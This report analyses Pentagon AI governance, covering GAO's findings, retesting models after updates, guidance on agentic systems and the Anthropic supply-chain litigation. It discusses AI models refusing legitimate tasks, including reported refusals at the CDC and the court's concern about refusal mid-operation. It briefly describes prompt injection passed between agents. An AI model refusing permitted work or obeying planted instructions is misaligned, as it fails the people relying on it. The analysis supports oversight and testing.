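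A May 2021 memorandum set out six "Responsible AI" tenets for putting the principles into practice. They cover governance, troops' trust, the product life cycle, requirements, cooperation with partners, and the workforce. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of the subject, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the document is a memo and "not a department instruction". A manager who ignores a tenet may therefore not be breaking a binding rule.

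Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023, is binding but much narrower. It governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review certain ones before development and again before fielding. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so Army Cyber Command's agents fall outside it. An assistant that summarises reports also falls outside it, even if a commander later relies on the summary to approve a strike. A language model built into a weapon to pick out targets for its operator would probably be covered.

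In international law, command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits the warehouse case badly because a model cannot commit a crime, and the officer who asked for a shorter document did not commit one either. A US officer can still face military punishment for negligence without having intended any harm. But investigators would have to establish what a careful officer would have done, which is difficult if nobody had measured how often the tool drops a caveat. The case would be much clearer if the commander had read a test report showing one serious omission in every 20 summaries and still approved the tool for targeting.

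The supplier may be harder to hold liable. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor can escape liability for a faulty design that followed the government's reasonably precise specifications, if it warned of the dangers it knew about. It is unclear whether this protection would cover a general-purpose model designed mainly for the public.

### What GAO found

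GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies its own principles. GAO surveyed ten components, such as military services and defence agencies, about one AI use case each. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

Most respondents reported taking at least initial steps towards following the tenets. Six had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment. This is partly a good sign, because a team that reports no risks may not have looked for any. Four said that no requirements for their case matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.

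These answers show that the gaps exist, but not how common they are. GAO selected its ten use cases rather than drawing them at random, and they are under 3% of the 378 that the department had reported by February 2026. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%, or 46 to 279 of the 378. Czyz said that some projects were at an early stage, when a team may not have written its requirements yet. An official who doesn't know about monitoring may work on a system that somebody else plans to monitor.

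GAO's findings about the central office are firmer because they don't rely on a sample. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts (45%) in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were incomplete. That count doesn't weight the efforts by importance, and some may matter little now.

The working council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Four components told GAO they had problems during the gap that collaboration could have eased. For instance, Air Force officials had trouble obtaining other components' practices while building their own governance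 system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned article that quotes the GAO report. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it meets.

ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that GAO recommended a charter and action on staffing, and that the department agreed to both. A charter requires almost no money, but staffing is less certain because CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

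GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to act on older recommendations, including one to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon partly agreed and planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. GAO had received no further information by September 2025. A separate GAO review found that the Pentagon did not require staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which testing terms to put in a contract. Without those lessons, each office that buys a model may have to discover the same contract problems for itself.

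### One office that promotes and checks

Congress laid the foundation for the CDAO in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Its head reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Feinberg moved the office under the undersecretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the CDAO's predecessor, thought the force would take it to mean that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters expected closer links between research and use.

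The pace of GenAI.mil has since settled Shanahan's worry about adoption, but the move may still have weakened oversight. Michael, the undersecretary, is also the department's most prominent promoter of AI, so the people who would report that a tool is failing now work for the official who wants everyone in the department to use it. Even the Responsible AI Division's task, CDAO officials told GAO, was to speed adoption by building trust through testing and monitoring. That aim can conflict with reporting a bad test result, so testers need someone to report to who has no stake in the launch.

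The authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, orders the Pentagon to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models, with a department-wide framework due by June 2027. The CDAO will lead the team, so the tests may improve without the testers becoming more independent. The act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09. This helps lawmakers follow autonomous weapons but does not cover chat assistants.

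Congress could go further and require the CDAO to report directly to the secretary of defense, an option the Congressional Research Service mentions. For fiscal year 2024, Congress ordered the same change for the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, another technology office.

### Allied advice on agents

American and allied cyber agencies jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, dated 1 May 2026 in CISA's official notice (2026). They wrote it for developers, vendors and operators, according to MeriTalk's *CISA offers guide for careful agentic AI adoption*. TechInformed reports that the US National Security Agency described it as an information sheet, so on its own it is advice rather than an order.

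The guidance's advice on low-risk tasks and narrow access concerns both security and purpose. It also treats an agentic system as more than a model. Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance*, a law firm's summary, describes several agents working together, each with its own language model, inputs, tools, permissions, outside data, memory and outputs. That is seven parts per agent, so a system of four agents has 28 parts that somebody could change or misconfigure.

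Reviewing each part separately can miss dangers that arise when the parts are combined. For example, an agent that reads contractors' files could pass a hidden instruction to one that can send email. An authorising official should therefore see a diagram of what each agent can pass to the others, and testers should try to break the whole system.

### What 300 clean trials prove

If testers give the summary tool 300 sets of reports and find no serious errors, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The same limit applies to an agent that completes 300 tasks without a serious error. For any large number n of trials without a serious error, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

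If the department used the tool 10,000 times a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 100. The last column of the table assumes five minutes to grade each trial, which is fast for a summary of several reports.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10,000 daily uses | Grading time |
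|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Up to 950 | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 100 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 10 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 1 | 2,500 hours |

Running 300 trials is plenty for travel forms, because a traveller will notice most mistakes and can correct them. But 300 trials alone could not justify an office's use of the system for summaries that feed a target list, where 100 serious errors a day would be intolerable.

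The estimate also holds only if graders notice every failure. If they miss 30% of them, a clean result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.4%, or 140 failures a day. The trials must also resemble the real work, but a representative sample may include few of the most serious cases. If one request in 20 concerns civilian sites, about 15 of the 300 trials will cover them, and 15 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18% for that group. With 500 such requests a day, that is up to 90 failures where mistakes do the most damage. Testers should include many more of those cases than a random sample would.

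Testing with ordinary requests also shows almost nothing about how a tool handles hostile documents. A tool could pass all 300 trials and still follow the first hidden instruction that somebody plants, so it needs a separate test by people who are trying to make such attacks work.

### Why an update calls for a new test

An update replaces some or all of the parameters of the model that the testers examined. The new model may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one did not. If each model fails six of 300 test questions and only one question is common to both, the update has fixed five errors and introduced five others. The score is the same, but staff who had learned where the old model makes mistakes will now look for them in the wrong places.

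Changes outside the model can have the same effect. A new standing instruction, search method or tool alters what enters the context window or what the model can do with it. A few dozen words in a prompt more than halved escalation scores in Elbaum and Panter's war game, so an office should not assume that a small change of wording is harmless.

Hegseth's target of getting new models to staff within 30 days of public release means regular retesting. One grader can complete a 300-trial test in about three working days, well within that limit. A 30,000-trial test would occupy about 16 graders for the whole month. The Pentagon could staff tests of that size for a few dangerous uses, but not for every agent that staff have built.

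The sensible approach is to give the old and new versions the same questions and have people examine the answers that differ, while the old version stays in service for the riskier tasks. Waiting also carries risks, because an older model may invent more facts or be more vulnerable to attacks. For drafting memos, a quick check and an early switch would usually be better.

### The dispute with Anthropic

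A supplier can also limit a model's use by contract. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil with Anthropic and asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and it refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes as normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

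Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argues that a company should not decide which lawful operations its equipment can support. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it supplies a critical tool and keeps control over lawful uses. That worry is reasonable, because a unit that has built its procedures around one model cannot easily replace it in the middle of a battle.

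The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. On 20 November Michael said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats it as undisputed that Anthropic had offered to keep only the two limits and that its terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. Michael may have meant earlier terms, or he may read the limit on autonomous warfare very broadly.

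The Pentagon had used two different statutes, and two courts reached opposite results.

| | District court, California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
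| Result | For Anthropic; an injunction blocks this designation | For the Pentagon, 2–1; it may exclude Claude from its contracts |

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* sets out the difference between the statutes, which explains why both rulings can stand. That difference doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about motive, since both worked from the same basic facts.

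In California, Judge Rita Lin found that once Claude was deployed, Anthropic could neither access it nor see how the Pentagon used it, so the company had no technical way to enforce its limits on Claude's use. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier, but she held that the wider punishment, which included a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, was unlawful.

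The appeals court gave more weight to what the model itself might do. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude could refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. The evidence included refusals at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would breach its terms. The court also found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

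Some of that evidence is weak. Lin's order describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. Amodei had also said the company never objected to particular military operations. But the appeals court had to decide only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, not whether Claude was dangerous, and courts usually defer to the executive on national security.

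The reasoning may also cause problems for other suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are black boxes too. All of them can refuse requests, and their developers train and can update them. Testing how often each model refuses legitimate military tasks would give better evidence of operational risk than the wording of a contract.

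On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

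### Who should set the limits?

Suppliers know most about how their models fail. If a supplier's tests show that its model cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians, the Pentagon should want to know before signing a contract. But suppliers are not elected, and they may change their terms when their owners or commercial interests change. One supplier's refusal to allow a military use also protects the public only if other suppliers refuse too, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many others to choose from.

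Commanders know the mission, the people who will use the tool and the harm a mistake would do, so they are best placed to decide that a model may draft a supply plan but not a target list. They need test results to make that decision well, but they are under pressure to move fast. Two commanders may set different limits for the same tool, which is fine for a drafting assistant but not for a tool used to surveil citizens.

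Legislators have the best claim to decide which uses no commander or company should be able to authorise. Because they act slowly, a rule about a particular model could be out of date before it takes effect, but rules about uses last longer. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" sets no limits beyond existing law, so it also permits uses that the law has failed to address.

It makes sense to divide these responsibilities. Suppliers should disclose what they have tested and where the model fails, and should be free to turn down a contract without punishment. The Pentagon can reasonably insist on a transition period so that no supplier can withdraw during an operation. Commanders should set limits for each task based on measured error rates, within boundaries that Congress has written into law.

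Different people would then decide on each of Amodei's two restrictions. Testers are partly responsible for judging whether a model is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon, and they can reassess this for each new model. Congress is responsible for deciding how far the armed forces may use AI to watch Americans, and a more accurate model would not settle that question.
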